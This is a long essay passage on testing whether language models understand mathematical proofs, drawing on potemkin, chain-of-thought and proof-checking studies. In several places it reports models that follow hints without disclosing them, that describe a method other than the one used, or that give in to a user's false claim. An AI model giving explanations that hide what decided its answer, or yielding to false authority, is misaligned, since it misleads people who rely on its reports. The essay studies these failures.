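In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) gave models of various sizes 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had already answered, 807 of them in mathematics. Each question had three wrong options. When a model chose a wrong one, it was the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. In another format, which scored the text of each option separately, the figure was only 39 to 44 percent. The models' mistakes therefore overlap with students' mistakes, but not closely. When people write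 all the options, multiple choice also can't reveal mistakes that no person would think of, which are the kind that matter here. The study tested only small or older open models.

An examiner can avoid assumptions about misunderstandings by asking many questions chosen at random. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model that gets 95 percent of a random sample right should get about 95 percent of similar questions right. A model that is wrong 1 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of answering 300 random questions without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 300 questions is good evidence that a model's error rate is below 1 percent. But 300 is a hundred times as many questions as a person needed in the toy exam. The evidence also covers only the kind of question sampled, and nobody has a complete list of questions about a proof to sample from.

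### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They used 32 concepts, made up of 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. None was a proof or a method of proof. They took a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood haikus.

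The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to use the same concepts in three ways: by classifying examples, by generating an example that met certain constraints, and by editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Over all models it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (In the conference proceedings Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.44 for the first, which looks like a slip, since the seven models' own rates average 0.55.)

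Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying so that 1 would correspond to guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. The models actually misclassified about 27 percent of the examples. Doubling makes the figure look worse and hard to compare with the other two, which they did not double, so it would be a mistake to halve those as well. In game theory, Gemini's error rate for generating examples is 1.00 with a standard error of zero, so it must have got every one wrong. If that figure had been doubled, Gemini would have got half of them right, and the standard error could not be zero.

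In some failures, GPT-4o explained a concept correctly but then failed to apply it. It explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it had to complete a third line that should rhyme with "out", it chose "soft", which sounds closer to "frost" and "lost" at the ends of the other two lines. When asked, it said that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. In a mathematical example from outside the 32 concepts, GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a length that would make a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a wrong one, though any number between 5 and 9 would have worked.

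The rates are harder to interpret than the examples because the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues judged that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways, but did not give such people the tasks. Some tasks were demanding. In game theory, a model might have to produce a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone could understand Pareto optimality and still get a number wrong. The seven models' rates for generating examples average about 0.71 in game theory but only 0.16 for psychological biases, which suggests that the constraints made a large difference.

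People also recite definitions they can't use. Many who know that a Shakespearean sonnet is in iambic pentameter couldn't write a line of it, and students can memorize the definition of a limit long before they can apply it. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it has shown a gap between explaining and applying, but not potemkin understanding in the paper's sense. That gap may well be wider in models than in people, but the study can't show by how much.

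Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, since they would not trust a student who could state the quadratic formula until they had seen her apply it. So they also simulated longer keystone sets, with up to four classification questions in addition to the definition, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more such questions correctly. The share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 to 0.40, which they call a modest gain. But ten right answers in a row is a strict standard, since a model that gets each question right 91 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 39 percent of the time.

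The models defined nearly every concept correctly, including the ones they then misused, so a correct definition could hardly help examiners tell which concepts a model would misuse. In Sühr and colleagues' terms, the definition question had a high α and could have only a small λ. This is the study's most useful result for an examiner who is about to take a model's explanation of a proof as a sign of understanding, and it doesn't depend on how people would have done.

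### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each one was an example. They call the rate of disagreement *incoherence* and double it in the same way, so that guessing would score 1. The overall score was 0.22, which means the two answers disagreed 11 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 in game theory, slightly worse than guessing.

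Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly had lower incoherence scores. GPT-o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, against 0.64 for GPT-4o, although Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 without such training. Low incoherence is a good sign, but it isn't enough for understanding, because a model that always rejected inductive proofs about odd numbers would never contradict itself.

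High incoherence is also a problem for the framework, in which each model has a single function f that gives each string one value. No such function describes a model that produces a string as a valid example and then calls it invalid. Some disagreement of this kind is healthy, as when a student finds a mistake in a proof she was happy with the night before.

A second automated test went beyond the 32 concepts by starting with questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. When a model got one right, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and write a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then graded all the answers without being told which were meant to be wrong. Its grades differed from the expected ones 31 percent of the time, which was again doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.62.

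Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound. They reason that an unexpected grade means the model went wrong in either answering or grading, and that the test misses cases where it went wrong in both. At best, this supports a lower bound of 31 percent, because the reasoning applies to the actual rate of disagreement, and 0.62 is twice that rate. It also assumes that the model gave wrong answers when told to. If a supposedly wrong answer was in fact right, and the model graded it as right, the test counts a potemkin even though the model may only have failed to follow instructions. This might help explain why GPT-o3-mini has a rate of 0.66 here despite being so coherent about the 32 concepts.

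### The gap in newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the potemkin experiment with 2026 models, and several of the seven original models are now two years old. Related experiments suggest that the gap has narrowed in the best models but not disappeared. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gave models 1,244 questions in which the prompt changed the meaning of a familiar term. GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition 99.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0 percent. This shows that the best models can apply a definition given in the prompt, even when it conflicts with the term's usual meaning. The rhyme scheme task that GPT-4o failed was harder only because the model had to supply the definition itself.

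Other results are less favourable. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models notice when someone uses a term in the wrong context but judge definitions unreliably, rejecting some correct ones and overlooking missing parts in others. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested frontier models on problems with invented laws of physics, such as force being mass times velocity. In 22 of the 30 trials in which a model made a mistake, it missed the mistake when assessing its own work. Thirty trials is a small sample, but models that miss their own mistakes are a problem for any test that relies on models to grade themselves.

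*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of models that can identify a fact but don't use it. It used very short stories in which a character doesn't know something important, such as that a product in a shop has a hidden defect. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what the character did or didn't know 99.4 percent of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9 percent of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50 percent, so the model's predictions were systematically wrong, as if the character had the missing information.

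A reminder of the character's state of mind raised the score for predicting behaviour from 28.9 to 63.2 percent. Adding a brief round of training on a related question, with the answer given, raised it to 69.7 percent. The reminder alone removed about half of the original failures. In those cases, the model seems to have had what it needed and not used it, since it would be odd to say that a sentence in the prompt had corrected a misunderstanding. Showing Llama an answered question from a similar story improved its predictions of behaviour to 66.0 percent, but its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent.

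Saxena and colleagues tested only three open models, with 7 to 20 billion weights, and leave open whether frontier models have the same gap. They also note that some people with certain clinical conditions can say what others believe but have trouble using it to predict what they will do. So a gap between stating and applying also occurs in people, though not one as large as Llama's. Van Duijn and colleagues treat potemkins as a related gap between knowing and doing, one that occurs within language, and describe models' understanding in use as "real but uneven".

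### A potemkin about a proof

Suppose a model explains the norm proof well and answers all seven exam questions, but when asked whether the proof also covers 13 × 5, it says that the proof covers only 5 × 13. This would be a potemkin, because no student who had passed the exam would think that the theorem depended on the order of the factors. A student might confuse the theorem with its converse or make a slip in the arithmetic. A slip in a long calculation would not count as a potemkin, since people who understand a proof make those too.

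An examiner could also adapt the test for incoherence. She would ask the model for two versions of the norm proof, one with a mistake in a single step, and then ask it in a separate conversation which version was wrong. Someone who knew the proof would have to confirm that the altered version contained a mistake, to avoid the weakness in the automated test. If the model failed to use part of the proof, the examiner could give it a hint, as teachers do to distinguish students who have forgotten to use an idea from those who never had it. For example, a model that finds only one way of writing 85 as a sum of two squares might find the other once she mentions that conjugates have the same norm.

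The published potemkin rates don't measure how common such mistakes are in explanations of proofs, because they come from sonnets, payoff tables and Reddit posts. A study of proofs would also need to give the same follow-up questions to students who had explained the proof as well as the models did, a comparison that Mancoridis and colleagues left out. Without it, researchers wouldn't know which mistakes only the models make.

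## Why training on text weakens the inference from a good explanation

A model that made only the mistakes students make would still be hard to examine if it could explain a proof well without understanding it. A good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding the more likely the model would be to give it without understanding, and probability theory makes this relationship exact.

### What a good explanation is worth

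Let U stand for "the candidate understands the proof" and E for "the candidate explains it well". Bayes's rule says that

odds of U after seeing E = odds of U before × P(E | U) / P(E | not U).

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a student who understands the norm proof explains it well with probability 0.9, and a student who doesn't understand it does so with probability 0.05. The ratio is then 18. After hearing a good explanation, a teacher who began with even odds should put the odds that the student understands at 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent.

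Now suppose that a model without understanding would also explain the proof well with probability 0.9, because its training text contains many such explanations. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a good explanation leaves the odds even. A bad explanation from the model would also leave them even, because models with and without understanding would be equally likely to give one. A bad explanation from the student would lower the teacher's confidence in the student from 50 percent to about 10.

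A correct answer to an unfamiliar question is better evidence of understanding. If a model without understanding would answer correctly with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a correct answer raises the probability of understanding from 50 to 75 percent. Three correct answers would raise it to about 96 percent, or odds of 27 to 1, if the answers were independent. But a single shortcut may be enough to answer all three questions, in which case the second and third answers add almost no evidence.

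The starting odds matter too. Someone who initially gives a candidate a 1 percent chance of understanding should raise that only to about 15 percent on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18. Searle's position is more extreme, since his argument implies that the ratio is 1 for any question put to a machine running a program.

The 0.05 for students comes from teachers' experience of many students who explained something badly and turned out, on further questioning, not to understand it. There is no set of models that everyone agrees lack understanding, so nobody can measure the corresponding number for models. An examiner can only name a particular way to explain a proof without understanding it, such as recall, and look for questions on which that method would fail.

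### Explanations that are already in the text

A person would struggle to explain many proofs well without understanding them. She would have to memorise a page or more for each theorem, and understanding the proofs is usually less work. Ananya's article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* quotes the computer scientist Nouha Dziri as saying that for humans understanding is "a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text". Dziri had helped show that GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about AI-generated text.

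A model can memorise much more easily than a pupil can. Dziri's team also trained GPT-3 on nearly all multiplication problems up to four digits by two. It was almost perfect on the problems it had seen but did poorly on new ones. Models sometimes got the intermediate steps wrong but still gave the right product, which Dziri took as a sign of recall.

A model can also do well by using associations that the examiner didn't notice. In one kind of test, a tree falls through a roof, the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and the model must say what "it" is. People write more about repairing roofs than about repairing trees, so a model can pick the roof from the word "repaired" alone. Ananya describes a study in which researchers garbled such sentences until they made no sense. The model RoBERTa still chose the expected answer at least 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

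The obvious remedy is to change the question so that recall and familiar associations no longer help. Researchers asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. Seven and two make nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Two, six and the carried 1 make nine again, so the answer is 100. GPT-4 did better than chance on such sums but far worse than in base 10. People who know how to carry also make more mistakes in base 9, so GPT-4's drop in accuracy is evidence of reliance on familiar sums only if it is larger than theirs.

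For the norm proof, an examiner could ask whether products of numbers of the form a² + 3ab − 5b² are again of that form. They are. Take a number j with j² = 3j + 5. The same equation has a second root, j′ = 3 − j, and

(a + bj)(a + bj′) = a² + 3ab − 5b²,

so the rest of the proof works as before, with j in place of i. For example, a = 2 and b = 1 give 5, and a = 3 and b = 1 give 13. Multiplying 2 + j by 3 + j gives 11 + 8j, and indeed 65 = 11² + 3·11·8 − 5·8². The examiner can pick the coefficients 3 and −5 at random, so the training text is unlikely to contain this calculation. To catch a model that always says yes, she can add a form for which the answer is no, such as 2a² + 3b², which can equal 2 but not 2 × 2.

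A model might know a general theorem about such forms and apply it here, as mathematicians do. Applying a theorem to a new case is one of the abilities the exam is meant to test.

Failures of recall can also make a model seem to understand less than it does. Berglund and colleagues found that models that had learned the name of a celebrity's parent often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent, a failure they call the *reversal curse*. The models reversed such facts without difficulty when the prompt contained them. An examiner who wants to test understanding rather than recall should therefore put the proof in the prompt.

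### Signs copied from people who understand

When a student says she finally sees why the conjugates are there, her teacher assumes she noticed something about the proof rather than learned the remark by studying what people who understand proofs tend to say. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised the corresponding problem for sentience, the capacity to feel, in an essay on York University's news site, YFile (2023). In a conversation with the engineer Blake Lemoine, Google's model LaMDA had generated the claim that being turned off would be like death and would scare it a lot. From a person, this would be good evidence of fear. But LaMDA was trained on text full of descriptions of fear that people had found believable, so it might well have produced the claim without feeling anything.

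Andrews and Birch call this the *gaming problem*. It can arise without an intention to deceive. Engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that is programmed to turn pressure into facial expressions, so its face shows pain when a trainee doctor presses too hard. When a crab nurses a wound, by contrast, nobody needs to worry that it has copied the behaviour from animals that feel pain. Andrews and Birch conclude that tests of AI sentience should look for deep features of a system's design, which it can't copy from human behaviour.

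Susan Schneider proposed testing only systems that have had no access to information about consciousness, to prevent gaming. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains why this may be impossible for language models. A model presumably has to have read about consciousness to understand the questions, but then it may be repeating what it read.

With proofs, the examiner can avoid this dilemma. A model can learn the words "norm" and "conjugate" from thousands of pages that never mention a² + 3ab − 5b², but it's hard to see how it could learn the word "pain" without also reading how people in pain talk. Mathematical answers are also much easier to check, because a copied answer to a new question is nearly always wrong, while a copied sentence about fear fits into almost any conversation.

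The problem extends to the tone of an explanation. A good lecturer says "the key idea is", warns that a step will look unmotivated, and pauses where students usually get lost. A model can learn where such remarks belong from other lectures, so an examiner should give the model little credit for them. If its explanation describes a step as key, the examiner can ask what would go wrong without that step.

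Schwitzgebel and Pober make a more general version of the argument in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They hold that we may assume that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, unless they were designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel defines a mimic as something that has a visible feature because of how an observer will react to its resemblance to something else. For example, the viceroy butterfly looks like the toxic monarch, so predators leave it alone. Someone who knows this can't infer from the viceroy's wings that it is toxic. It may still be toxic, but showing that would take separate evidence.

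The book applies this to linguistic understanding as well as consciousness, and counts Searle's room and Bender and Koller's octopus as mimics. It rightly says that the argument removes a reason to believe that mimics understand, without proving that they don't. A calculator is not a mimic, because its designers built it to follow arithmetic, not to resemble people who can add. AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is not a mimic either.

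Language models used to be clear cases of mimicry, but developers now also reward them for being right, and the book grants that this weakens the mimicry argument. It still recommends scepticism because, it argues, pretraining on human text best explains models' humanlike outputs. That explanation is less convincing for mathematics than for small talk. Most text that resembles a proof doesn't prove anything, so if a model correctly proves something new, resemblance to human text can't fully explain the proof, though it may still explain the friendly explanation that follows.

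### Whether the explanation reports the reasoning

A teacher who hears a good explanation of a proof expects good answers to her next questions, because she assumes that both come from the same grasp of the proof. If separate processes produced them, she could infer little about the answers from the explanation. The assumption is fairly safe for a student who has worked through the proof slowly, but it failed, for example, when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59.

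Many models write out steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests testing a step by replacing it with its negation and judging it irrelevant if the answer stays the same. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a large experiment of this kind on small open models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one of its written steps, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.

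With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics problems, compared with 22.3 percent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning tasks. Numerical errors alone led to wrong answers in 64.5 percent of cases on hard multi-step arithmetic, so the kind of error was not the main cause of these differences. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a similar pattern elsewhere, in which answers depended more on the written steps when problems needed more computation and when developers had trained the model for reasoning.

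On easy problems, then, the written steps may have little effect on the model's answer. But a model that reaches the right answer despite a wrong number in its steps may instead have noticed and corrected the error, as a mathematician would with her own notes. Jia and Mu tried to separate cases where the model corrected the error from cases where it silently ignored it. The share of each depended heavily on the instructions they gave to the model that sorted the cases, although the two people who checked a sample mostly found that the error had been silently ignored. If the pattern holds for proofs, a model's written steps will be least informative about how it reaches its answers on easy, familiar proofs, which are also the ones it is likely to explain best.

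Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured the importance of steps without inserting errors in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). At each step of a solution, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, in similar words. The first check changed nothing, but during the second the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the share of completions reaching the original answer rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

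When other language models were asked to pick out from the text the steps that mattered, they did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score that the noise in the measurements would allow. Special training helped them a good deal with solutions that ended in a wrong answer but much less with correct ones, which makes it less useful to an examiner, who mostly wants to know which steps mattered in a correct explanation.

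Du and colleagues also found that in 61 percent of one small reasoning model's solutions, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point, including before it wrote the first step. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began its response, but this doesn't follow, because the 50 completions include reasoning of their own. Someone who always gets long division right by working it out on paper would also have a high chance of success before writing anything. For the same reason, a step can be essential and still score zero if the model would have written it in nearly every completion.

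Another common test puts a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that an expert thinks the answer is B. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it, and Jia and Mu cite a study in which reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the caveat that a model may leave out a hint because its written reasoning is incomplete rather than false. People leave things out too, but if the hint settled the answer, an explanation that omits it is a poor guide to what the model will do without the hint.

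A better test of sincerity is to check whether the model's other answers fit the reason it gave. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that changes the factors a model called decisive and checks whether its answers change accordingly. Suppose a model says that 1,943 is not a sum of two squares because it leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. This reason is valid, since a square leaves remainder 0 or 1, and two of those can't add up to 3. The examiner can then ask about other numbers that leave remainder 3, such as 35 and 10,003. If the model says that 10,003 is a sum of two squares, the reason it gave was not what decided its answer about 1,943. The model should also need a different reason to reject 21, which leaves remainder 1 but isn't a sum of two squares either.

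A model could pass this test even if it reached its first answer in a different way from the one it explained. But its explanation would still predict its answers to new questions, which is most of what a teacher wants from a student's explanation.

### A speaker with settled views

A student who explains why norms multiply will usually say much the same to a different teacher the next day, because the explanation expresses a view she holds. A pretrained model learned from millions of writers who disagree with each other, and it was trained to continue text by any of them.

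Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, considers the idea that conversational agents "merely" role-play. Such an agent may play a range of characters at once rather than a single fixed one. Shanahan's topic is consciousness, but the idea matters for explanations too. A model that explains the norm proof in the role of a patient lecturer may not give the same explanation in another role.

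A model that is playing a role can still have real mathematical ability. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, but to play someone who correctly answers every question about Gaussian integers, the actor needs a source of correct answers. However, the model may not show the same ability in the next conversation. Role play also makes bad answers harder to interpret. In human text, a page full of mistakes is usually followed by more mistakes, so a model that answers badly in a confused conversation may be continuing the confusion and might answer well elsewhere.

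Suppose, for example, that a model has correctly explained why the norm proof doesn't extend to sums of three squares. The user replies, falsely, that a professor has shown that it does, and the model agrees and produces an argument. Students also give in to authority, but a teacher can often tell whether a student has changed her mind or is being polite. It's unclear what that difference would mean for a model. Preference training could make models more likely to give in if raters like responses that agree with them. The experiments with hints show that an expert's supposed opinion can change a model's answer, though they use ready-made questions rather than a long argument with a user.

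The evidence on models' steadiness in general is more encouraging. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For example, someone who thinks an event is 40 percent likely should accept a bet on it at 2 to 1, and should also act if told to act whenever the probability is above a third. Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number, its degree of belief, and used that number to predict its other answers.

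For the most capable models, the estimated belief ranked the model's answers to two cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. So these models often answer as if they had one view of a case, whatever form the question takes. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder also found that these beliefs changed as a model reasoned, so two conversations that began the same way could end with different beliefs. They didn't test mathematics or conversations in which users push back.

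An examiner could test steadiness on a proof by asking the same question in three separate conversations, offering no opinion in the first, stating the right answer in the second, and confidently stating a wrong one in the third. The mathematics in the model's answers should be the same each time. But if the model has said that the proof extends to three squares, it should change its answer when she points out that 3 and 5 are sums of three squares and their product, 15, is not. It should not change a correct answer just because she says she is a professor.

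### What the objective leaves open

The discussion so far covers what training rewards but leaves open how the network produces the rewarded output. Defenders of models can therefore reply that predicting the next line of a new proof may require following the proof.

Suppose a new paper defines j by j² = 3j + 5 and, a page later, contains the line "(2 + j)(3 + j) =". A network that multiplies correctly can give "11 + 8j" a probability near 1, for a loss near zero. If the network has learned only the usual form of such expressions, it might spread its probability evenly over a hundred candidates, for a loss of about 4.6. Training on many lines like this pushes the network towards doing the algebra.

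This reply is correct about what is possible, and the network that adds modulo 113 is an example. But training pushes a network towards the general method only if simpler methods fail on the training text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that learned from records of taxi rides in Manhattan and predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers reconstructed its street map from its predictions, they found impossible streets and flyovers. Its performance collapsed when they added unusual but legal detours. Models trained on the orbits of planets predicted the orbits accurately, but the force laws behind their predictions were not Newton's and didn't carry over well to new problems.

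A model trained on randomly generated Othello games learned a coherent version of the game, while one trained on human championship games did not. Random games reach every kind of position, but championship games cover only a small part of what the rules allow. Van Duijn and colleagues infer that a model recovers the structure of its subject to the extent that its training data require it. Published proofs are more like championship games, since mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts. Next-token prediction on published mathematics might therefore leave gaps where nothing has been written, and those gaps are good places for an examiner to test.

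In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for effects of the training objective in models' mistakes. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task was decoding a message in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Anyone who knows the number can decode nonsense as reliably as a sensible sentence. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words.

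The gap suggests that GPT-4 was decoding only partly by rule, since a reader who shifts every letter correctly has no need to guess. People also make errors of this kind, as when a reader misses a typing mistake in a familiar phrase, and favouring the likelier reading makes sense when someone isn't sure what a message says.

The next year, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better, particularly on unusual versions of familiar tasks. For example, it scored 99.9 percent when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, and 100 percent when using the usual first letters. But on the shifted messages its accuracy still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It also used more tokens before giving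 improbable answers, so these apparently took more processing even when they were correct.

These models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models decode messages. The method is still useful because it predicts where a system trained on text will be weakest, and an examiner can choose questions whose correct answers would be improbable as text. For example, the correct answer might be that a theorem doesn't extend to the next case, which would be improbable if the training text contains many more proofs that generalise than warnings about proofs that don't.

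### What checked answers repair

Reinforcement learning on checked answers changes several of these assumptions. A program scores the final answer or formal proof, so a model can't get the reward just by resembling human writing. The model also trains on its own attempts, including many that no mathematician would publish, which may make its training data more like the random Othello games. When a problem is new to the model, a correct proof is therefore much better evidence of mathematical ability than it was when models were trained only to continue text.

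Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think language models should no longer be compared to parrots, because a parrot learns nothing from its own utterances. Models first learn to imitate people thinking out loud, and further training refines the imitation until they can try an approach, notice a mistake and use what they have written to find a better one. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this simulation of reasoning is a form of reasoning, though a brittle one, and that it doesn't require a full understanding of the concepts involved. If they are right about the second point, even a model's correct reasoning leaves some doubt about its understanding. Avigad's account leaves less room for such doubt. A model that could also motivate the steps and adapt them to new cases would have much of what he means by understanding, and where its reasoning proved brittle, it would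 lack some of those abilities.

A reward for right answers doesn't directly reward sincere explanations, so a model that solves a problem one way and describes another receives the full reward if its answer is right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a chain of thought is "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning", and advises judging models by success, verification and robustness instead of by how many steps they write. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association, across several models and sets of problems, between how faithful the written reasoning was and whether the answer was correct.

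Models are usually rewarded for their explanations in preference training, where graders can notice a false statement or a missing step, so their feedback improves explanations. But if graders can't tell which steps mattered, as the results of Du and colleagues suggest, they will reward an explanation that sounds right as much as one that reports what happened. Preference training may therefore make models that don't understand a proof more likely to give a pleasing explanation, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

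Researchers have tried to reward faithfulness more directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists methods that make a model's answers depend more on its written steps, and others that reward explanations from which an observer can predict the model's behaviour. An examiner has good reason to prefer a model trained in the second way, because she should be able to predict from its explanation of the norm proof which questions it will get right. Developers could train a model to teach in a similar way, by giving its explanations to students, asking them new questions with checkable answers, and rewarding the model when they do well. Its explanations might then become very good, but the model would be learning what helps students, which may not be how it found the proof.

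## Experiments that separate following a proof from reproducing one

A student who has only memorised the norm proof gets stuck if the examiner rewrites it in unfamiliar symbols. If asked to prove the false version, for sums of three squares, she may well hand in the same proof with a few letters changed. A student who follows the proof copes with the new symbols and rejects the false version. Researchers have tested models both ways, by changing something that doesn't affect the argument, such as a name, to see whether the model still succeeds, and by changing something that does, such as the truth of the theorem, to see whether the model's answer changes too.

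### New names and irrelevant details

The Natural Number Game is a set of Lean exercises in which players prove the basic facts of arithmetic from a few axioms. Proofs of these facts are widely available online, so a model could recall many of them by name. To prevent this, *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) replaced the names of the operations, definitions, axioms and theorems with random strings.

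Suppose, for example, that a prompt gives two rules about an object k, a function q and an operation ⊛:

a ⊛ k = a

a ⊛ q(b) = q(a ⊛ b)

The task is to prove that k ⊛ a = a for every a reachable from k by repeatedly applying q. The proof is by induction. The first rule gives k ⊛ k = k. If k ⊛ b = b, then the second rule gives k ⊛ q(b) = q(k ⊛ b) = q(b). With 0 for k, "add one" for q and plus for ⊛, this is the usual proof that 0 + a = a, but one can find the proof without recognising this.

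Li gave 68 theorems to five models at six levels of name scrambling, five times each, and checked the proofs with Lean. Every model took longer when the names were random, but only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems. The other three, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, are all reasoning models. They clearly didn't depend much on the names, but Li's conclusion that they kept the same accuracy is a little strong, because GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 is close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that the test may have missed a small drop.

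This supports the view that understanding is ability. It also fits inferentialism, because the models correctly used symbols whose only meaning was the role the axioms gave them. The simplest rival explanation is that the models recognised ordinary arithmetic by its shape and recalled the proofs. Li admits this possibility, but reports that no model translated the strings back or mentioned Peano's axioms. That is weak evidence against recall, since models often leave things out of their written reasoning. However, recognising arithmetic in disguise would itself be some evidence of understanding, because Avigad's list of abilities includes seeing that one proof is related to another.

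In an older and better-known experiment, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added a clause meant to be irrelevant to school word problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. People still cite this as evidence that models only match patterns. A retest in March 2026, with newly written clauses, found a similar drop at first. But many of the clauses could reasonably have changed the answer. One said that three of a player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. Another model judged the added clause truly irrelevant in 117 of the 945 questions, and on those the drop almost disappeared, even for the 2024 version of GPT-4o. So the models had mostly been making sensible guesses about unclear questions.

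### A proof language learned from the prompt

Li's models still wrote in Lean, which was already familiar to many of them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026) had 24 models write proofs in NDL, a small logic language described in the prompt. The statements are built from letters such as A and B and have no subject matter, so the models can't rely on knowledge of a topic. A program checks the proofs.

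The easiest writing task had 400 problems, most with no more than three different letters. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, writing flawless proofs for 93 and 92 percent of the problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also used a lenient checker, which repaired slips in notation but still rejected any conclusion that didn't follow. Both models scored 99 percent with this checker. It raised scores by 19 points on average, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60 to 94 percent.

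In one of its failures, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained its strategy clearly and correctly, then went wrong near the start of the formal proof. In NDL, "P and Q and R" means "P and (Q and R)", so the left half is P, but Gemini took it to be "P and Q". In Hamami and Morris's terms, Gemini had the plan but got an inference wrong. People also make mistakes like this in a notation they have only just learned. The reverse happened when Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but misdescribed its method.

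A harder task had 300 problems and allowed bigger steps, each stating anything that follows from at most five earlier statements. Arkoudas and Batzoglou added the limit of five because OpenAI's models had tried to derive the goal from all the premises in a single line, which is valid but explains nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 72 percent of these problems and GPT-5.2 solved 53 percent. On the hardest kind of problem, no model reached 40 percent.

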